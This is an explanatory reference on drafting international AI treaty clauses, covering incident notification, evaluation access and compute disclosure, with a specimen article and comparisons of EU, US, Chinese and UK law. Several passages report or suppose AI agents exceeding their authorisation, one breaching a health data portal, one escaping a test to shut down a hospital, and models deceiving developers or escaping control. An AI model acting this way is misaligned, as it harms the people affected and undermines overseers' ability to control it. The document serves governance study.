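# Model clauses for international AI agreements on evaluation access, incident sharing and compute disclosure

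## What a model clause is and where it would be used

A model clause is treaty text drafted in advance for governments to adapt and put into an agreement. It usually covers a single subject in a few paragraphs, with alternatives in square brackets where negotiators are likely to disagree. International organisations, foreign ministries and research institutes write such clauses. In 2003, for instance, the European Union settled on a standard clause against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and its negotiators have since proposed it to partner countries for agreements mainly about trade or cooperation.

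Model clauses on artificial intelligence would mostly concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but the risks fall on people everywhere (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A government elsewhere cannot license the developer and depends heavily on what other governments and foreign companies choose to tell it. An agreement could make some of this disclosure mandatory. The clauses would cover evaluation access (letting outsiders test a model), incident sharing (telling other states when an AI system has caused serious harm or, on wider definitions, nearly has) and compute disclosure (reporting chips, data centres or training runs).

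A model clause is easily confused with a model law, a standard contract term or a full draft treaty. A model law, such as the United Nations' 1996 model law on electronic commerce, binds people and companies inside one country once its legislature enacts it. A standard contract term binds whoever signs the contract, so an AI company and a testing firm could use one without any government taking part. A full draft treaty has its own institutions and its own rules on joining and leaving, and its articles depend on one another. For example, an article on inspections may be useless without the inspectorate that another article creates. The drafter of a model clause does not know whether the host agreement will be a trade pact with a tribunal or a two-page memorandum between science ministries, so the clause must either contain what it needs or rely only on features that almost every agreement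 has.

### Binding and non-binding forms

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main body of rules on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. An agreement is therefore a treaty if the governments meant to take on legal duties, which officials show mainly by their choice of words. In a treaty they write that "the Parties shall notify" each other and that the text "enters into force", while in a memorandum they write that "the Participants intend to notify" each other and that the text "comes into effect".

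If a clause says that states "shall" report incidents, a state that fails to report one breaks international law. The other side can demand that it comply and make good the damage, suspend its own performance if the breach is serious enough, and go to a court or tribunal if both have accepted one. If the clause says only that states "intend to" report incidents, the other side can do no more than complain. A treaty also usually needs ratification, often after a vote in parliament, and until then a state that has signed it must only refrain from defeating its purpose. A minister or agency head can sign a non-binding memorandum quickly and replace it the following year.

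The verb alone does not determine whether a text is binding or how easily a breach can be proved. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister maintained that he had never meant to conclude an agreement. Careful drafters of memoranda therefore add a sentence stating that the text creates no legal obligations. Conversely, "shall endeavour to" and "shall, as appropriate" are treaty language, but breaches of them are hard to prove.

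People disagree about whether a non-binding text is worth having. In the Paris Declaration of 10 November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), governments and AI companies backed information sharing and early warning of serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content, but he argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that voluntary standards for the AI industry have failed before and will fail again without regulators to follow them up.

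However, the declaration included companies, which could not have been parties to a treaty between states. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies signed and accepted some independent testing of their models. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Martin-Bariteau's objection probably has most force when keeping a promise immediately hurts the party that made it, as when a government has to report an embarrassing failure to a rival, and less for an exchange of testing methods, from which both sides gain each time.

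### The parts of a clause

The working parts are easiest to see in an actual text.

> **This specimen is for illustration only. No government has proposed or adopted it.**
>
> **Article X: Notification of serious AI incidents**
>
> 1. "Serious AI incident" means an event in which an AI system [caused] [caused, or would have caused but for chance or timely intervention,] harm at or above the level in Annex A.
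>
> 2. When a Party learns of a serious AI incident that began on its territory and affects or may affect another Party, its competent authority shall notify the other Party's competent authority within [24] [72] hours.
>
> 3. The notice shall use the form in Annex B and give the time and nature of the incident, the system involved, the known effects and any measures under way.
>
> 4. The receiving Party shall use the notice only to prevent or limit harm, and shall not pass it outside its government without the notifying Party's written consent.
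>
> 5. A Party that believes another has failed to meet a duty under this Article may request consultations, which shall begin within 14 days. If the consultations fail, the requesting Party may suspend its own notices to the other Party.

| Part | What drafters have to settle | In the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count | Harm above a set level, with or without near misses |
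| Trigger | What brings the duty into play | A Party learns of an incident that may affect another Party |
| Who owes the duty | Which state must act | The state where the incident began |
| Who receives | Where the notice goes | The competent authority (a named national body) of the affected state |
| Content | What the notice must contain | Time, nature, system, effects, measures |
| Deadline | How fast, and counted from when | 24 or 72 hours after the Party learns of the incident |
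| Confidentiality | What the recipient may do with the notice | Use it against harm only; no onward disclosure without consent |
| Breach | What follows a failure | Consultations, then suspension of notices |

The definition is separate from the trigger because an incident may meet the definition without putting another Party at risk. If an AI system shuts down a hospital in the country where it runs, for example, that may trigger nothing. The bracketed words in paragraph 1 determine what happens when someone stops an AI system just in time. Such cases do occur. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Without the bracketed words, a government would not have to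 report any such event that stopped short of the harm level.

The word "learns" in paragraph 2 leaves a larger gap. The treaty binds only the state, while the facts about an incident sit with the company, so a government that never obliges its developers to report could honestly claim ignorance, and the notification deadline would not start to run. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. A stricter clause would add a paragraph requiring every Party to set up such a system, but it would be harder to sign because it would commit governments to new legislation.

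A notice with technical detail is more useful to the recipient but more dangerous to the sender, so a government will resist a long list of required contents in paragraph 3 unless it trusts the confidentiality terms in paragraph 4. If a ministry rewrites the specimen as a memorandum and changes "shall" to "intend to", the duty to notify becomes an intention. It is easy to overlook that the recipient's promise to keep the notice to itself does too. Without that legal protection, the sender may send less. Paragraph 5 would also lose most of its purpose, because there would be no legal duty to breach.

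The sanction in paragraph 5, suspending notices, is weak even in a treaty. A state would use it reluctantly because it leaves the other side less informed about incidents that could spread back across the border. Drafters who want stronger enforcement can provide for disputes to go to a tribunal or a conference of the parties, if the host agreement has one.

### Why technical numbers go into an annex

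The specimen has no figures for deaths, financial loss or hours of disruption, which would go in Annex A. Drafters usually keep such numbers out of the main text because amending a treaty article tends to require a fresh ratification by each party, which can take years, while the right number for an AI clause may change within months. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. As developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing, a fixed threshold like this covers fewer of the models it was meant for.

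An annex is normally part of the treaty and binds the parties just as the articles do. A number placed in an annex is therefore easier to change only if the drafters write a separate amendment procedure for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, if the executive council recommends a technical change to an annex, the change counts as approved unless a party objects within 90 days.

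The drawback of this convenience is that whoever controls Annex A in the specimen controls how often the duty applies. Lowering the harm level by a factor of ten could multiply the number of notices without changing the article. A government worried about this will ask for a veto over the annex or want the figure put back in the main text. Forms, contact lists and reporting formats don't raise this concern, so even cautious governments can leave them to officials.

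### What each kind of clause would give and what it would risk

Evaluation access is an outside tester's permission and technical means to examine a model. It would let another state learn first-hand whether a model its citizens can use could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether the developer's safeguards hold. Few governments can obtain this by order. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped as at 30 July 2026, which exclude the US and China, only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The developer's home state risks a leak of the model or of the company's methods. It also gives away intelligence, because a finding that a model is good at attacking a certain kind of software helps an attacker as much as a defender. And it can promise only what its own law allows it to deliver. If it has no power over its developers,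 it would have to legislate first or promise only to encourage them to give access.

The main benefit of incident sharing is that the affected government learns of the problem sooner. VOA mentions an Australian statement that an agent from OpenAI, the US developer, had breached a government health data portal. Prompt notice in such a case would let the affected government look for the intrusion, close the hole and warn others, and would make officials less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. But the notifying state admits a failure, may expose one of its companies to legal claims, and shows a possible rival what its systems can do and which weaknesses they found. Two states that both have large AI industries might benefit about equally over time. If one state has many developers and the other has none, the first would give most of the notices and would want something else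 in return.

Compute disclosure can come earlier than evaluation access or incident sharing. A frontier training run occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months, so reports on chips, data centres and planned runs can alert other states to a powerful model before it exists. Those states would also learn who is able to build one, and they would have a baseline if governments later agreed on limits. But the disclosing state would reveal its industrial plans, its shortages and perhaps the location of sites that an enemy could sabotage. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the general problem as a "security-transparency tradeoff", in which monitoring intrusive enough to show compliance is likely to expose sensitive information too. A single national total for computing power would reveal little, but a distrustful rival could not check it.

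### What exists in December 2026

Governments drafting such clauses in December 2026 can draw on researchers' proposals, non-binding declarations and memoranda, and one announced channel between the US and China. As of 19 November 2026, no agreement known to be in force obliges states to notify each other of AI incidents or to open frontier models to another state's testers. This does not cover EU law, trade agreements or the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and such a duty could still exist there. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and had one by September, from the EU, according to Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). With its three-month waiting period, it cannot enter into force before 2027. The San Francisco Declaration, which the US and nine partners signed in mid-November, concerns supply chains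 and sets up working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The US-China channel came out of a September summit that ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as under construction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

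## Four views on what governments should agree

Some people think the AI channel that the United States and China announced in September requires far too little, while others think it goes about as far as is wise. Most of the debate in 2026 falls into four positions: a binding treaty with inspections, an agreement to report incidents and little else for now, non-binding cooperation between the institutes that test models, and national rules without shared obligations. People can hold more than one. Several supporters of a treaty would accept a reporting channel as a first step, and the US administration agreed to the channel although it rejects international controls.

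### A binding treaty with verification

The most detailed case for a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

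Scher and colleagues' argument starts from the fact that an AI model's behaviour emerges from automated training. Developers don't write it by hand, so nobody can give a model a particular goal directly or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, and there would be no second attempt. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure is a summary of opinions, not a measurement, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since a much smaller chance of extinction would still be large by the standards of those industries.

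Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did. On this view, a halt requires a treaty rather than strict national laws, because it works only if it covers everyone, and the parties will accept it only if they can check on each other.

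The draft therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep all but small groups of them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They would also ban research into better training methods, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, so a cap on computing alone would only slow it down. They expect the research ban to be enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to break it, and governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest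 part of the verification plan, since a few people with an idea are much harder to find than a data centre. If a state or company broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power lies and makes the rules quicker to change. A related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power more widely. It accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the parties would elect the other ten members. A simple majority could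 approve a surprise inspection and no member would have a veto, so the council could send inspectors to the US or China over that country's objection. Smaller states would find this fairer, but it would be harder for the US and China, the two countries that matter most, to sign.

Scher and colleagues list many of the agreement's drawbacks. It would give up some of the benefits of better AI, end the US lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and give governments powers that an authoritarian could abuse. It might also fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to choose between relying on the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. The scheme also assumes that progress will keep requiring large amounts of computing, and they see early signs that this may be changing. They accept that the political will did not exist in 2025 but want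 a text ready in case it appears. *If Anyone Builds It* is more modest about the drafting. Its writers say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, that their numbers are guesses, and that separate treaties would probably cover different parts of the draft. Someone compiling model clauses could therefore borrow an article on, say, chip inventories without accepting the whole plan.

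In March 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a less drastic, conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could continue above a computing threshold, but auditors would examine their models, their information security and how they run their companies. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. This treaty would restrict development less than the MIRI draft, which starts with a halt, but it depends on audits that can detect danger. Scher and colleagues reply to such proposals that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous.

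The idea of a cap on computing is older than either proposal. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a short draft treaty that would mainly set a global limit on the computing used to train a model, with talks on an enforcement agency to follow. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, now calls for a ban on superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot". In November, according to VOA, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban, along with a pause on advanced AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, support one premise of this position, that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

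### Notification of incidents first

Supporters of a narrow agreement on incidents think a treaty will take too long, though they don't necessarily object to one. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi C. Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin make this case for the US and China. They call an incident channel only a small step, but one in the right direction. Accidents can happen before a treaty is agreed, and a government that receives a warning can limit the damage with or without one.

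A narrow agreement also requires little of either side. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the September arrangements would not restrain either country's AI work or change the balance of power, and that they include no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by rivals to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The US and the Soviet Union adopted many such measures during the Cold War, even though they agreed on little else.

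This group worries most about a misunderstanding between nuclear powers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals on military AI shortly before the September summit. As The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes them, if one country's AI system interfered with another's nuclear command network, the second government could have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The system might have malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or fallen into somebody else's hands, and the second government would struggle to tell which. A prompt message from the first government could explain what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the proposed notices could cover such actions, along with rogue AI systems detected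 anywhere in the world.

However, a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The recipient is better able to judge whether to believe the message if it has dealt with the same officials before and found them truthful, which is a good reason to start talks early. Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from past dialogues that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit.

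The maritime precedent is only partly reassuring. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran US diplomat recalls that past AI talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues, but still regards talking as the first step. A channel that either side can suspend over a political dispute may be unavailable when relations are at their worst, which is when a misread accident would be most dangerous.

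Lee and Hedlin see a more immediate problem in the reporting gap that weakened the specimen clause, which both countries share. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents and dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has ample authority over its companies but splits oversight among several ministries and agencies, and many of its best technical experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin want both countries to fix this domestically without waiting for a binding agreement. Triolo adds in VOA that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, possibly inside existing AI institutes, and that it will last only if sensitive information shared through it is kept secure.

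Other experts in the same VOA report would accept less at first. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

### Shared testing methods before duties

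People who favour technical cooperation think the institutes should first work out test methods together, without legal duties, and that governments can decide later what to make compulsory. If a treaty required every party to test new models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon before anyone had agreed how to run the test, each government could choose an easy one and report that its companies' models had passed.

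The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, wants the US and China to start with how to test models for extreme risks, which it compares to crash-testing cars before sale. It thinks there is a new opportunity to do this because both sides now have people concerned about these risks. Its main example is Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. This is encouraging, but one executive's comparison does not show that the two governments would get the same result from running the same test on the same model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also want a dialogue, one that builds a common understanding of AI's risks and opportunities without trying to negotiate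 specific outcomes. Unofficial contacts can prepare for it. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China on which they argued, as researchers rather than officials, that losing control of AI is a risk for both countries.

This kind of cooperation exposes relatively little, because two institutes can compare how they look for a danger without sharing what they found in any particular model. It also suits governments that refuse anything binding. Even the Trump administration has accepted the principle. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

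Friendly governments already have some experience of this kind of cooperation. In November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta, on its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. The pilot needed no treaty, but it didn't need Meta's permission either, because Meta had published the model for anyone to download. It is therefore little evidence of whether such cooperation can give governments access to a model that a company keeps on its own servers, which is the harder problem for a clause on evaluation access.

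It is also unclear who would take part for China, which, according to Lee and Hedlin, has no single specialised body comparable to CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISSI itself has little money. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, although US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. A methods exchange would let poorly funded testers avoid repeating each other's work, though it would not fix the funding shortage.

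Testing methods can be sensitive too. A thorough test of whether a model can help make a weapon may list the steps a weapon-maker has to get right, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. Institutes from rival states would probably have to begin with general matters, such as how to report results or how many times to repeat a test, and leave the most dangerous subjects until they trusted each other more. This would postpone cooperation on the extreme risks that the Carnegie Endowment puts first.

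### National rules first

The US administration's position starts from the US lead in AI. President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed very careful management. The administration objects to foreigners having a say in that management, and to rules that would reduce the growth the US expects. Trump also credited American AI with spreading prosperity around the world, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

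There is a security argument as well as an economic one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, was for US companies to stay ahead. If he is right, an agreement that slowed the US would weaken everyone who relies on American defences, and one that made the US disclose details of its models and data centres would help China catch up. Scher and colleagues, who support a treaty, concede that their proposed agreement would end the US lead and might leak secrets. They ask governments to accept this to avoid extinction, but someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has no reason to agree.

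The administration's actions fit the argument. On 16 November, days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Washington is more willing to make commitments with partners it trusts. According to Asianet Newsable, the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries provides a framework for protecting sensitive technologies, so this cooperation is partly a way to keep secrets within the group.

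Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, reaches a similar practical conclusion but does not share Trump's dislike of regulation. According to VOA, he thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US and China can achieve given their current relations. The US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and neither position encourages restraint. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. His judgement is about what is feasible, so it could change if the gap widened or a serious accident frightened both governments.

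Suspicion of shared limits exists in China as well as the US. Tom's Hardware reports a Chinese concern that slowing AI could be a way to hamper China's development, and ChinaTalk mentions a Chinese state-media article that accused the US of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

This position is weak because it assumes that national rules exist. Lee and Hedlin write that the US industry still largely regulates itself, and that the White House accord leading companies signed in September contains no duty to report to regulators and no deadlines. That month Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The reason for refusing international duties therefore applies to domestic ones too. A supporter could answer that US rules, unlike a promise from Beijing, would at least be enforceable, but this works only once the rules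 are in place.

In practice the administration has accepted commitments that require little of it, including the alert channel and the exchange of testing practices. China's account of the November meeting in Shenzhen included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

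### Where the views part

**Harm or danger as the trigger.** Kyle Chan of Brookings, interviewed by VOA, expects the US and China to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's likely trigger, an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources, could apply before anyone is hurt. Scher and colleagues would act earlier still, when somebody plans a large training run, because they believe that the first serious harm from a superintelligence could be the last. The choice affects how much a clause relies on honesty. A hospital shut down by an AI system knows that something has happened and can ask why nobody gave notice, but the company may be the only one to know when a system misbehaves inside its laboratory. A danger trigger therefore needs either effective domestic reporting rules or inspectors. Governments that will accept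 neither can realistically promise only to report harm, even if they would learn more from near misses.

**How deep access should go.** The MIRI draft requires inspectors in data centres, while an agreement on notices requires no access. The disagreement is partly about whether the model or the foreign inspector is more dangerous. If a model might cause a catastrophe, a leaked trade secret matters little by comparison. If it is an ordinary commercial product with some risky uses, a rival's inspector may be the bigger threat. Shared methods can avoid this disagreement for a time, because each country can run the same test on its own models. But other countries then have to trust the reported results, and one of them will eventually ask to examine a model itself.

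**What compute figures prove.** Supporters of a treaty consider compute the best thing to count because large training runs need physical equipment that outsiders can find. A declared figure proves much less. Scher and colleagues expect the US and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they insist on physical inspection. Even an accurate figure becomes less meaningful over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft requires no approval or monitoring below that level. They conclude that governments must restrict research as well. A government that finds a research ban unacceptable could instead conclude that compute figures are useful as an early warning but a poor basis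 for a permanent limit.

**The views differ on whether weak wording helps or hinders stronger wording later.** Scher and colleagues describe a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency, and say arms control has usually developed this way. *If Anyone Builds It* does not recommend smaller steps that leave AI research running, because it argues that the situation is already out of hand. Starting weak has a good precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued nonbinding guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments drew on them to draft a binding convention, which they adopted within five months. The guidelines helped because the disaster had created the will to go further, which the guidelines could not have done on their own.

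The example from AI is less encouraging. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had extended the principle to military AI in general, but VOA found no written statement from the talks that included it, so the broader principle is no firmer than the original. Its scope is also unclear. In the same interview Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover minor operations, but the second would not. Jiang had warned about this kind of problem before the September summit, when he asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different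 amounts of machine autonomy.

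## What national laws already require of AI developers

A government can share with its treaty partners only what domestic developers report to it or what it learns in other ways, such as from a victim's complaint, a news story or a government test in which a model misbehaves. If the law does not require developers to report, the government and its treaty partners depend on them to report voluntarily.

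Domestic deadlines also affect how soon treaty partners learn of an incident. If developers have fifteen days to tell their government and the government has another 72 hours to tell its treaty partners, the partners may not hear until the eighteenth day. Confidentiality rules can prevent a report from being shared abroad at all. A negotiator can promise more than domestic law provides, but keeping that promise takes new legislation, which no negotiator can guarantee. Most negotiators will therefore start from the definitions, duties and thresholds already in their own law and resist a clause that goes much further.

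### Four sets of rules compared

The EU has the most complete rules. Its AI Act of 2024 is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply. In the United States, the duties come from state laws, mainly California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act. China relies on its rules for generative AI services and cybersecurity incidents. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute.

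| | European Union | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers under California law and, from January 2027, New York law; no specific federal duty | Providers of generative AI services to the public; network operators | No AI-specific duty on model developers |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of a model, or loss of control, that kills or injures; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Unlawful content or use; cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | No definition in statute |
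| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code adds 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: 72 hours | None fixed for content; usually 4 hours for cybersecurity incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | None |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | California: Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services | The competent department; for cybersecurity, usually the provincial cyberspace office | None |
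| Officials' right to test models | The AI Office may evaluate a model and demand access | None in SB 53 | Authorities may inspect a service and demand explanations and technical help | None; testing is by agreement |
| Sharing with foreign governments | Allowed with regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement | SB 53 names only state and federal recipients | No rule specific to AI incidents; companies need approval to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police | No rule specific to AI incidents |

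Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test and shuts down a foreign hospital's computers for a day, but nobody is hurt. If the company offers the model in the EU and has signed the code, it would probably have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, though the event might be reportable if the agent deceived its developer along the way. A British developer would have no AI-specific duty to report the event. China's cybersecurity rules would fit a Chinese developer's case badly, because they require the operator of the affected network to report, and here that is the hospital. A treaty clause requiring notice of this event would go beyond the law in three of the four places.

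### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A missed deadline is much easier to prove than an undue delay, but a regulator or court can still decide that a delay was undue. Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little far when they argue that a duty without a stated period has no point at which a company can breach it.

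The code's safety chapter, which appears in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. A root cause analysis can follow in updates, which are due at least every four weeks, or in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has not signed the code must still report to the AI Office, but it has not accepted these deadlines.

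The AI Office also has powers that most foreign testers lack. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have a body that evaluates AI, but that only the AI Office can act on what it finds.

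Article 78 may be the most useful provision for a treaty drafter. It allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if a confidentiality arrangement gives adequate protection. A confidentiality paragraph in a model clause could provide that arrangement, so the EU might be able to join an agreement without changing its law. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter have encouraged the AI Office to cooperate closely with other jurisdictions, as long as it respects trade secrets.

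The same experts assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have these duties, and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. The EU may therefore have a stronger legal right than the US government to hear about an incident involving an American model. The specimen clause in this reference would rarely require the EU to share such a report, because it puts the duty to notify on the state where the incident began. If drafters want the EU to share these reports, they need to extend the duty to any party that receives one.

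### The United States

California's incident reports are short by comparison. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a US law firm, they must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Brookings notes that the state attorney general can impose civil penalties. Sidley, another law firm, says the office that receives developers' reports also takes reports from the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says that every three months developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, which could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

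It is less certain that any of this would reach the officials who deal with foreign governments. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The text doesn't require them to send the federal government anything. This could cause a dispute under a treaty whose deadline starts when a party "learns" of an incident. International law generally treats regional authorities as part of the state, so another government could argue that the United States learned of an incident when California did, even if no federal official had. A clause should settle this, preferably by making each party arrange for its regional authorities to forward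 reports.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a safety incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version of the bill tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline, which differs from California's. A developer that operates in both states might as well prepare one report and send it to both within New York's time limit.

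Other states have acted or tried to, including Illinois (SB 315) and Utah (HB 286). The Utah bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within fifteen days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Such reports would have been useful for the incident channel that the same administration agreed to set up with China seven months later.

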